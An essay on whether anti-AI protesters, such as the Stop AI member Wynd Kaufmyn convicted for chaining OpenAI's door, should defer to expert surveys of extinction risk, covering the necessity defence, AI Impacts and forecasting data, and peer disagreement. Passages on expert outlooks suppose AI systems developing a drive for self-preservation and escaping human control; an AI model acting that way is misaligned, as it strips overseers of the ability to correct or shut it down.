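# Peer disagreement and whether AI protesters may act on high estimates of extinction risk

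## The protesters and the argument that they should defer

Since 2024 a small number of people have broken the law to obstruct companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, because they think the technology may well kill everyone. Most AI researchers who have estimated that risk put it much lower than these protesters seem to. Philosophers who work on the epistemology of disagreement ask what you should believe once you learn that people at least as well placed as you have considered the same question and reached a different answer. A further, practical question is whether protesters who ought to lower their estimates may still act on their original ones.

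### The blockade of OpenAI and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Stop AI is a small, loosely organised group of activists from the east side of San Francisco Bay that wants a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at virtually every mental task. Its co-founder Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors, and another member, Guido Reichstadter, ran a steel chain through the front door's handles and locked it. "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action," Reichstadter said beforehand, as KQED reported in *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. The offices were closed that day, so the chain probably kept out few people, if any.

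The protesters then sat down in front of the door. OpenAI called the police, who told them they were on private property and could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, a woman in her late sixties who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years.

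Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. She and her co-defendants, Reichstadter and Kirchner, never denied blocking the door. They wanted a trial for the publicity, and in November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed the subpoena the next month. Kaufmyn, the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city, went to court on June 1, 2026. She had told reporters that she would accept the consequences and cared mainly about "getting the message out", as Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

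By June 9 the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. On June 22 she announced her sentence, which *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) reported as 14 days in jail, fines and fees that she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Each day in jail earned two days of credit, so she would serve seven days. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems, which would leave three convictions. Kaufmyn began her term on August 14. *'Regain Your Humanity'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described her as the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest.

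### What the necessity defence requires

Kaufmyn had hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Reichstadter had already appealed to it when speaking at the door. The defence is narrow in California, and it had just become harder to use. A month before the trial, the state's Court of Appeal decided *People v. Hsiung*, a case about animal rights activists who had entered poultry farms. John Simpson, a lawyer, summarises the ruling in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. The defendant must have faced an emergency that threatened physical harm and had no lawful alternative. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a veterinarian and trained their volunteers well in advance, and the court took this planning as evidence against an emergency. It also noted that the defendant had not tried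 an official channel for complaints about cruelty.

California's standard jury instruction on necessity also requires that the defendant actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too. The defendant must prove both on the balance of probabilities.

Sincerity would have been the easy half for Kaufmyn, who had accepted jail for her view. The reasonable-person half is where disagreement among experts gets into the courtroom, since a prosecutor can point to the many researchers who think extinction unlikely and the defence can call researchers who do not. But the belief also has to be about the right thing. Thinking that AI is terribly dangerous is not enough: the defendant must have thought that *chaining this door* was necessary to avert the danger. That is a good deal harder to believe of a closed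 office on a Saturday, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. And the police had offered a lawful way to go on protesting, a few feet away, though Kaufmyn could reply that a protest on the sidewalk does not stop anybody from building anything. (Nor, one might answer, did the chain.)

The published accounts of the trial do not settle whether the judge let the jury consider any of this. On the morning of June 1, Mishaan still had to argue for the defence. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reported afterwards that the jury was not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors weighed the point. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and prominent AI researcher, testified as an expert witness for the defence. This also suggests that they weighed it, since it is hard to see why a court would hear him in a plain trespass case.

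But that testimony about the danger could have reached Kaufmyn's jury through a mistake-of-law defense, without any instruction on necessity. The court in *Hsiung* rejected the necessity defense but held that the defendant could argue a mistake of law. Some crimes require a specific intent, and as Simpson explains, a person who believes in good faith, though wrongly, that necessity makes a trespass lawful may lack that intent. Kaufmyn was charged with such a crime, trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Neither the prosecutors' announcement of the verdict nor the local report of the sentence mentions an instruction on necessity.

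The gap matters less here than it might seem. Whether or not the jurors considered necessity, nobody can cite their verdict as a finding that Kaufmyn's estimate of the risk was too high. If they never considered it, the verdict has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. If they did, they could have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still rejected the defense because there was no emergency or because she had lawful alternatives. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, welcomed the verdict as a message that protesters may not endanger public safety as a means to an end, and that reading is fair. Stop AI had billed the trial as the first time a jury of ordinary people would be asked about extinction from AI, but a verdict of guilty or not guilty could not show what the jurors thought about that risk.

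### Later protests, and protests about other things

The protests have grown since. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public, police arrested four people outside its San Francisco headquarters (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). The four had blocked the entrance during a protest of more than 100 people (Focal News, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They included AI researchers as well as laypeople (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026).

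Four days later Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the same building. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, lists some of Callender's demands: Anthropic should stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Callender promised to stop if the company met any one of eight conditions, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The strike reached its tenth day on December 2, Pho reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). In 2025, Reichstadter had fasted for 30 days at Anthropic's offices, while Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted at Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode, The San Francisco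 Standard (2025) reported.

A hunger strike outside an office can be legal, and most of the harm falls on the striker. An argument against lawbreaking therefore does not apply to Callender, but the question of whether the striker's estimate of the danger is too high still does. Violence is at the other extreme. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. Stop AI and a separate group, Pause AI, both condemned the attack and said that the suspect had never been a member, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Nonviolent lawbreaking, of the kind that Kaufmyn went to jail for, lies between these extremes and is the case that needs an argument.

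Many people also break the law over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In August 2026 more than 30 students occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them. The students were protesting about jobs, water use and political influence (Khan 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*). Others have been jailed over data centres in their own communities (Wilkins 2026, *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*), and a protest at OpenAI earlier that year concerned its work for the American military (Platformer, *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*). A student's objection to a data centre's water use doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, so it would be no stronger or weaker if every expert put that risk at zero.

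### What probabilities the protesters have stated

The protesters who go to jail over the probability of extinction have mostly not said what they think that probability is. At a press conference in November 2025, Kaufmyn spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which KQED quoted. This gives a time frame but no probability, since "credible" could mean 2% or 60%. Reichstadter said at the same event that the companies were pushing humanity towards a cliff and that no one knew how close the edge was, which is closer to a refusal to estimate. On the day of the blockade, Kirchner argued without using probability, saying that nobody can prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever, which is true at almost any level of risk. Coverage of the November 2026 hunger strike gives no figure from Callender either, only the demand for a warning that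 AI "might" kill everyone.

Stop AI's collective position sounds stronger. In November 2025 Levy, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported the group's claim that further AI development *will* cause human extinction. By June 2026 Gazetteer SF was reporting a weaker claim, that it will *likely* do so. Taken literally, "likely" means a probability above one half, and "will" means a probability close to one. Yet as of December 2025, the group's members often cited a much lower estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks. He gave a 20% chance that AI could "wipe us out".

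Protesters' estimates of extinction risk vary, and so does their distance from expert opinion. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. A protester who thinks extinction is nearly certain differs from that by a factor of ten or more, while one who accepts the 20% estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, differs by a factor of two to four. Critics who want to say that a protester is far out of line with expert opinion should first find out what that protester's estimate is, and protesters could help by stating it.

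### The argument for deference

The following example introduces the terms used in the argument. Suppose you notice a crack over a bedroom window and think it 60% likely that the house is sinking. Your **credence**, or degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6. Your sister, who has owned old houses for as long as you have and has been right about them about as often, has a credence of 0.2. She is your **epistemic peer** on this question, meaning that she is about as likely as you are to be right. Five structural engineers then give credences of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. They are your **epistemic superiors** on this question because they are more likely than you to be right. People are peers or superiors only on particular questions, and the engineers are not your superiors on whether the house is worth keeping. The **expert median** is 0.05, the middle figure when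 the engineers' credences are put in order. If you lower your credence because theirs are lower, and not because you have followed their calculations, that is **deference**.

Most people would defer about the crack. The argument that AI protesters should do likewise, and should therefore stay away from other people's doors, can be set out in five premises:

1. Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are far lower than the protesters' estimates.
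2. Those experts are at least the protesters' epistemic peers on this question.
3. On learning that peers or superiors disagree, one should move one's credence towards theirs.
4. One should act on the credence one ought to have, even if it is not the credence one has.
5. At the credence the protesters ought to have, their lawbreaking is not justified.

Therefore, the protesters should not break the law.

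The argument is good in that anyone who rejects it has to give up something that sounds like common sense. It does not assume that the protesters are acting in bad faith or that the experts are right, only that the protesters are not justified in being so sure that the experts are wrong. Its weakness is that premise 3 leaves open how far the protesters should move towards the experts' view, while premise 5 requires them to have moved far enough. Showing that Kaufmyn should be somewhat less worried is not enough to show that she was wrong to protest.

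The first four premises also contain nothing peculiar to protesters. Put "developers" in their place, and turn "lower" into "higher", and they apply to anyone at an AI company who thinks the danger negligible and builds the thing anyway. That person, too, has peers and superiors who disagree, Hinton and Russell among them. If deference is a duty it binds the people inside the locked door as much as those sitting in front of it. (Some of the people inside may not need to move far. Kaufmyn gave as one of her reasons Altman's own remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".)

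Each premise can be doubted. Premise 1 compares a survey median with credences that the protesters have mostly never stated, and a median may not tell us much when respondents disagree so widely. Premise 2 can be doubted because people who are skilled at building AI systems may not be skilled at forecasting what those systems will do to humanity, and because some of the experts side with the protesters. David Krueger, an AI researcher, stood with Stop AI on the morning of the trial and urged people to take nonviolent direct action. Premise 3 is the view called conciliationism, and philosophers who hold a steadfast view deny that disagreement always obliges you to revise your belief.

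Premise 4 is open to question because we do not always want people to act on the credence that deference would give them. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent is supposed to vote to acquit, even if the other eleven disagree and are no less capable. Premise 5 may also fail, even if the other four hold. With a credence of 0.05, you would probably not sell the house at a loss, but you might well move a child's bed away from the wall. A 5% chance that everyone dies is a larger risk than people accept from almost any other technology. Whether it could justify chaining a door shut depends partly on how much that would lower the risk, which the surveyed experts were never asked to estimate.

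## What AI experts estimate and what their median measures

The 5% that people quote as the experts' view comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 18,500 invitations arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' guesses are worth having, but they don't think that publishing AI research makes anyone a good forecaster.

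Nearly all respondents gave a probability for something like extinction, but they didn't all answer the same question. AI Impacts showed each respondent one of three randomly chosen questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also asked nearly all of them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of extremely bad.

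| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome, if machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

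The 10% median is odd because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet respondents who saw the narrower question gave higher estimates, as also happened in the 2022 survey. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. People may find an outcome easier to believe in once someone has named a way for it to happen. A critic can cite this survey for an expert median of 5%, and a protester can cite it for one of 10%.

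### The age of these figures

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote that the results "should be out soon", in reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). That autumn, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) again used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

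The 2023 respondents, taken together, expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) cites a collection of manuscripts on AI's progress in mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026. Even if such progress has led the same researchers to expect faster advances, the earlier surveys offer little support for inferring that they would now give higher figures for extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, the respondents' forecast for machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%.

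A newer poll nevertheless suggests that AI researchers' mood has shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much opinion has changed. Wanting to slow down is also compatible with almost any estimate of extinction risk above zero.

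### Other experts, other medians

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees, most of whom were leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Few people make a career of AI safety unless they already think AI may be very dangerous, so this group would probably give high estimates whether or not the danger is real.

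The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower estimates from a forecasting tournament it held in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, and 80 experts on various global risks. It also asked a stricter question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median forecast was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The middle 90% of forecasts from both groups ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

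The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2026 it asked them about AI's impact on society by 2040 and the arrival of human-level AI, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in an earlier round the median expert had expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century". That forecast is about the size of AI's impact and leaves open whether the impact will be good or bad, so an expert could make it while putting the probability of extinction at 0.1% or at 30%.

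O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, deliberately avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote something, only 3% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were at least as great. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

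The 3% result is consistent with the 5% median. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and mass misinformation at 95% may well name misinformation as the greater worry. (Similarly, 86% of the AI Impacts respondents who were asked thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.) O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control, another 4%, separately from existential risk, although losing control of AI is the usual explanation of how it would cause extinction. Their 3% measures researchers' priorities, and the team said in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power". The result shows that protesters care about something most researchers don't put first, which is a different disagreement from the one in premise 1.

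A figure can also look more alarming than it is when "catastrophe" is defined broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, an amount that a single bad hurricane can cause.

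### What you cannot see from a median

The five engineers who looked at the crack had a median credence of 0.05. Their mean was higher, at 0.12, because one of them was at 0.4. If that engineer looks again and arrives at 0.9, the mean rises to 0.22 but the median stays at 0.05, because it doesn't depend on how far above or below it the other estimates are.

AI researchers' estimates vary widely. On the general question, where the median was 5%, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk calculates from the 2023 data. The mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. The middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, so the upper quartile was at least 19%, which means that about a quarter of these researchers gave a figure of roughly 20% or more. Many people who publish AI research therefore give estimates at least as high as those of a protester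 who says 20%, but very few go as high as 90%, since no more than about one researcher in twenty went above 70%.

The AI Impacts question also combines extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and the safety leaders' question did something similar. Someone who thinks AI has a 35% chance of taking control from humanity for good, and that everybody dies in one such case in four, would answer 35% to the combined question but put extinction at about 9%. One of the safety leaders did put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that its respondents may have had little literal extinction in mind. This helps critics of the protesters. The experts' median for extinction alone can't be higher than their median for extinction or disempowerment, so anyone who says that AI will probably kill everyone is at least as far from the experts'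 median for extinction as from the published one.

The estimates also cover different periods. AI Impacts asked about all time and about the next 100 years, while the safety leaders and the tournament forecasters gave estimates for the period up to 2100. Kaufmyn spoke of one to three years. None of these surveys contains an estimate for so short a period, and a researcher who gives 5% for all time must give 5% or less for the next three years.

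The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. In one striking experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI and got a median of 5%. It then gave other graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was lower by a factor of about 750,000. If AI researchers' answers changed as much, their own median of 5% would not be a meaningful estimate of the risk.

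AI Impacts gives some good reasons to doubt that respondents' real estimates are tiny. A researcher who privately thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to type a whole number, will type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny fraction. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chance to compare AI with other remote dangers, gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. The experiment is still a reason not to rely heavily on the exact number. Another is that researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do all *tasks* by 2047 but all *occupations* only by 2116, a 69-year gap that nobody has explained well.

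### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Soon after the results came out, several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, had declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that they came from the point of view of people who already fear AI, and that some told respondents to assume that machines able to outdo people at everything will exist. He is right about the assumption, but it doesn't undermine the main results. Only one of the four questions in the table above includes it, the one about extremely bad outcomes, and that question produced the lowest mean.

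Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted answering the AI Impacts survey because it asked respondents to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Most of the questions did not specify a mechanism. But estimates were higher where the survey named one, loss of control, so it is hard to argue that vagueness inflated the other estimates.

Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations while those keen to be heard reply. No technical method can settle which conferences to include, because somebody has to decide whose papers make them an AI expert, and a different decision might give a different median.

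Critics also noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a grave threat. Grace replied that a survey on this question was worth having and that she had written at length against the case for extinction. AI Impacts adds that much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each so that unconcerned people would take part too, which would make little sense if the aim were to frighten the public.

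The harder objection concerns the 85% who never replied to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI would be less likely to open a survey about it and would have given lower estimates if they had. Selection can change such estimates substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when organisers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

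AI Impacts has a decent reply to the objection that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people deciding whether to open it did not know the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished, and the median would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out had been less worried than everyone else. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, so the result did not come from a group of people already worried about the subject. This can't show what the majority who didn't respond would have said, and if most of them would have said 1%, the true median is lower. But that would require people with low estimates to have been more likely to decline, and the vague invitation gave them little reason to.

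O'Donovan and colleagues complain instead that asking experts for a probability tells you little about the variety of their opinions. This is a fair criticism of headlines that say "5%", but an odd one to make of the survey, because its spread from 0% to 70% is among the clearest evidence of variety that anyone has. Their own survey also got answers from a smaller share of the people invited. The 7.6% response rate they give counts everyone who started, but the 4,260 sets of answers they analysed come to about 4% of the 99,516 invitations.

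### What individual researchers said in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that many colleagues in the industry privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as Common Dreams reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside older figures: 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hubinger's figure is for literal extinction within about ten years, which makes it much more alarming than a survey answer of 10% with no time limit.

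Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, gave no number in the statements that news outlets quoted. Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano also predicted that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then most people could die. To get a probability of extinction from this prediction, we would need to know how likely Christiano thinks it is that people will build superintelligence that way. The prediction is also about the deaths of most people, which would not be extinction.

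Klainerman cites higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put extinction at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) records estimates of an existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). These people chose to speak, so they aren't a representative sample, but their estimates show that some people who work on these systems put the risk far above the survey medians.

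In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. (Shendruk also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily the time period gets changed.) Such figures are statements of somebody's confidence, not calculations from a record of past extinctions, but so are LeCun's zero and every answer behind the 5% median. A critic who rejects all such numbers can't then use them as evidence against the protesters.

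Language models' estimates don't help either. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models, and their median answer was 10%, with nearly all between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so these estimates probably come from human opinion.

### How large the gap is

How far a protester's estimate is from the experts' depends on the protester and on which experts you ask. The table below compares two protesters with each group of experts. One puts the risk of extinction at 20%, the Hinton figure that Stop AI's members cite. The other puts it at 90%, to represent those who think extinction is nearly certain.

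| Experts | Outcome and period | Median | Protester at 20% | Protester at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | about 50 times higher | about 240 times higher |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 7 times higher | 30 times higher |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, any time | 5% | 4 times higher | 18 times higher |
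| AI researchers, 2023, asked about loss of control | Extinction or disempowerment, any time | 10% | 2 times higher | 9 times higher |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | slightly lower | 3.6 times higher |

There is no single expert median, and the highest in the table is about 65 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from differences in the questions, but everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same question, and superforecasters and domain experts still differed roughly tenfold. The most defensible single number is 5%, provided that anyone citing it adds that it was the median answer of people publishing AI research in 2023, that it covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and that about a quarter of those people said roughly 20% or more.

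Premise 1 is therefore true of a protester who thinks extinction is nearly certain, whichever experts you pick, because even the safety leaders, the most worried group, give estimates far below 90%. For a protester at 20%, the premise is true if the experts are superforecasters, false if they are safety leaders, and arguable if they are AI researchers, whose median is 5% but whose mean is 16%. A critic of that protester has to choose a group of experts and defend the choice.

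Developers' estimates can also be far from the experts'. An estimate of 0.1% from someone at an AI company is one-fiftieth of the researchers' median of 5%, while a protester who is certain of extinction is at only 20 times the median. In percentage points, however, the protester is much further from the median, at 95 points compared with about 5.

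## Who counts as an expert or a peer on extinction from AI

According to Premise 2, the surveyed experts are at least the protesters' peers on whether AI will kill everyone. Many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey are probably much better than Kaufmyn at training neural networks, but that alone doesn't show that they are better judges of extinction risk.

### Two accounts of what a peer is

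On one account, your peer on a question is someone who has seen the same evidence and arguments as you and who matches you in intelligence, freedom from bias and other intellectual virtues. On the other, your peer is anyone who is as likely as you to get the question right. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, uses an example to show how the accounts differ. Alex, a professional mathematician, reasons better than you do about mathematics, but you are both equally likely to get 4 × 12 right. The virtue account makes Alex your superior on that question, which seems wrong, so Cosker-Rowland prefers the likelihood account. Premise 2 also depends on the likelihood account.

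Alex's training doesn't help with 4 × 12 because the problem is too easy. Training can also fail to help when a question is too far outside it, and a protester may suspect that extinction is too far outside machine learning. The virtues still matter as evidence, because nobody has a record of past extinctions to check and we can only guess who is more likely to be right from what usually goes with being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, attentiveness and bias, among other things. Two people can differ on most of these and still be equally likely to be right. A researcher who knows a great deal about AI but spent two minutes on the survey question might be as likely to be right as an activist who knows rather less but has thought about little else for three years.

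### Independence

A protester can't rate a researcher's credentials lower merely because the researcher gives a low estimate, since that would violate **Independence**. As Vavova (2014) states this rule in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, when you judge the credentials of somebody who disagrees with you, you shouldn't rely on the disputed belief or on the reasoning that led you to it.

Suppose a protester who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 90% learns that a researcher puts it at 2%. To follow the rule, the protester first sets aside the 90% and the arguments for it, such as the claim that nobody can control something much smarter than themselves. The protester then considers what each of them has studied and for how long, how their past predictions turned out, and what each stands to gain. On that basis alone, the protester asks who would be more likely to be right if the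 two of them disagreed about extinction. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) holds that the protester should defer to the researcher in proportion to how likely the researcher would be to be right.

The philosopher David Christensen, whom Vavova quotes, defends Independence by describing how people could reason if they ignored it. Anyone could argue that since P is true, someone who denies P must be wrong this time, however reliable she usually is. A layperson could dismiss a whole profession this way. A protester who did this to a hundred researchers would conclude that he had judged better than all of them, without having checked anything. The rule also stops a researcher from dismissing protesters as cranks *because* they put the risk at 90%.

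Independence leaves some room for trusting yourself. Elga lets you consider the circumstances of a disagreement, such as that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and even how absurd you find the other answer. If you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner and you get $28 while your friend gets $280, you may trust your own figure, because you could have said beforehand that an answer that strikes you as insane is probably wrong. But Elga adds that you can lose this advantage once you learn that your friend finds your answer just as insane. A protester who finds Yann LeCun's near-zero estimate insane may therefore not be able to dismiss it on that ground, since people who put the risk of extinction near zero tend to find an estimate of 90% just as insane.

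### Whether AI risk is tangled like abortion

This works well for a multiplication, because you can set aside your reasoning about it without disturbing the rest of your beliefs. Elga thinks abortion is different. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They have argued about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights figure in a correct ethical theory, and Ann thinks Beth got most of it wrong. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong about it and doesn't count her as a peer.

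A natural objection is that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about what she thought of Beth, because she would have set aside too many of her own views, including those about what makes a person good at ethics. She would have no independent basis for judging Beth, so the demand to give Beth's opinion equal weight would not apply.

A protester would gain a lot if AI risk were like this, and in some ways it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, found that opinions clustered into two outlooks. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals tended to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, while people who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation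 tended to think that researchers should worry. Field connects this to a difference of method that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had described. Some people reason from the faults of existing systems, while others reason about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that seem implausible for present ones. If you think such thought experiments are worthless, you will think poorly of anyone who relies on them, whatever the topic.

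Still, the dispute about AI is less bound up with other disagreements than Ann and Beth's. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. Ann and Beth probably couldn't draw up such a list about souls. People on both sides of the AI dispute also agree about most of computer science, and they can check each other's predictions afterwards.

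It would be odd for a protester to cite Hinton's Nobel Prize to sceptics as a reason to listen to him while still insisting that the two sides share no common ground and that no one can assess experts without first settling the dispute.

### What experts know, and what they don't

Most protesters can't settle the technical questions themselves, and neither can most of their critics. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between rival experts. He suggests comparing how well they argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, and their credentials, interests, biases and track records. You can do all of this without first deciding how likely extinction is.

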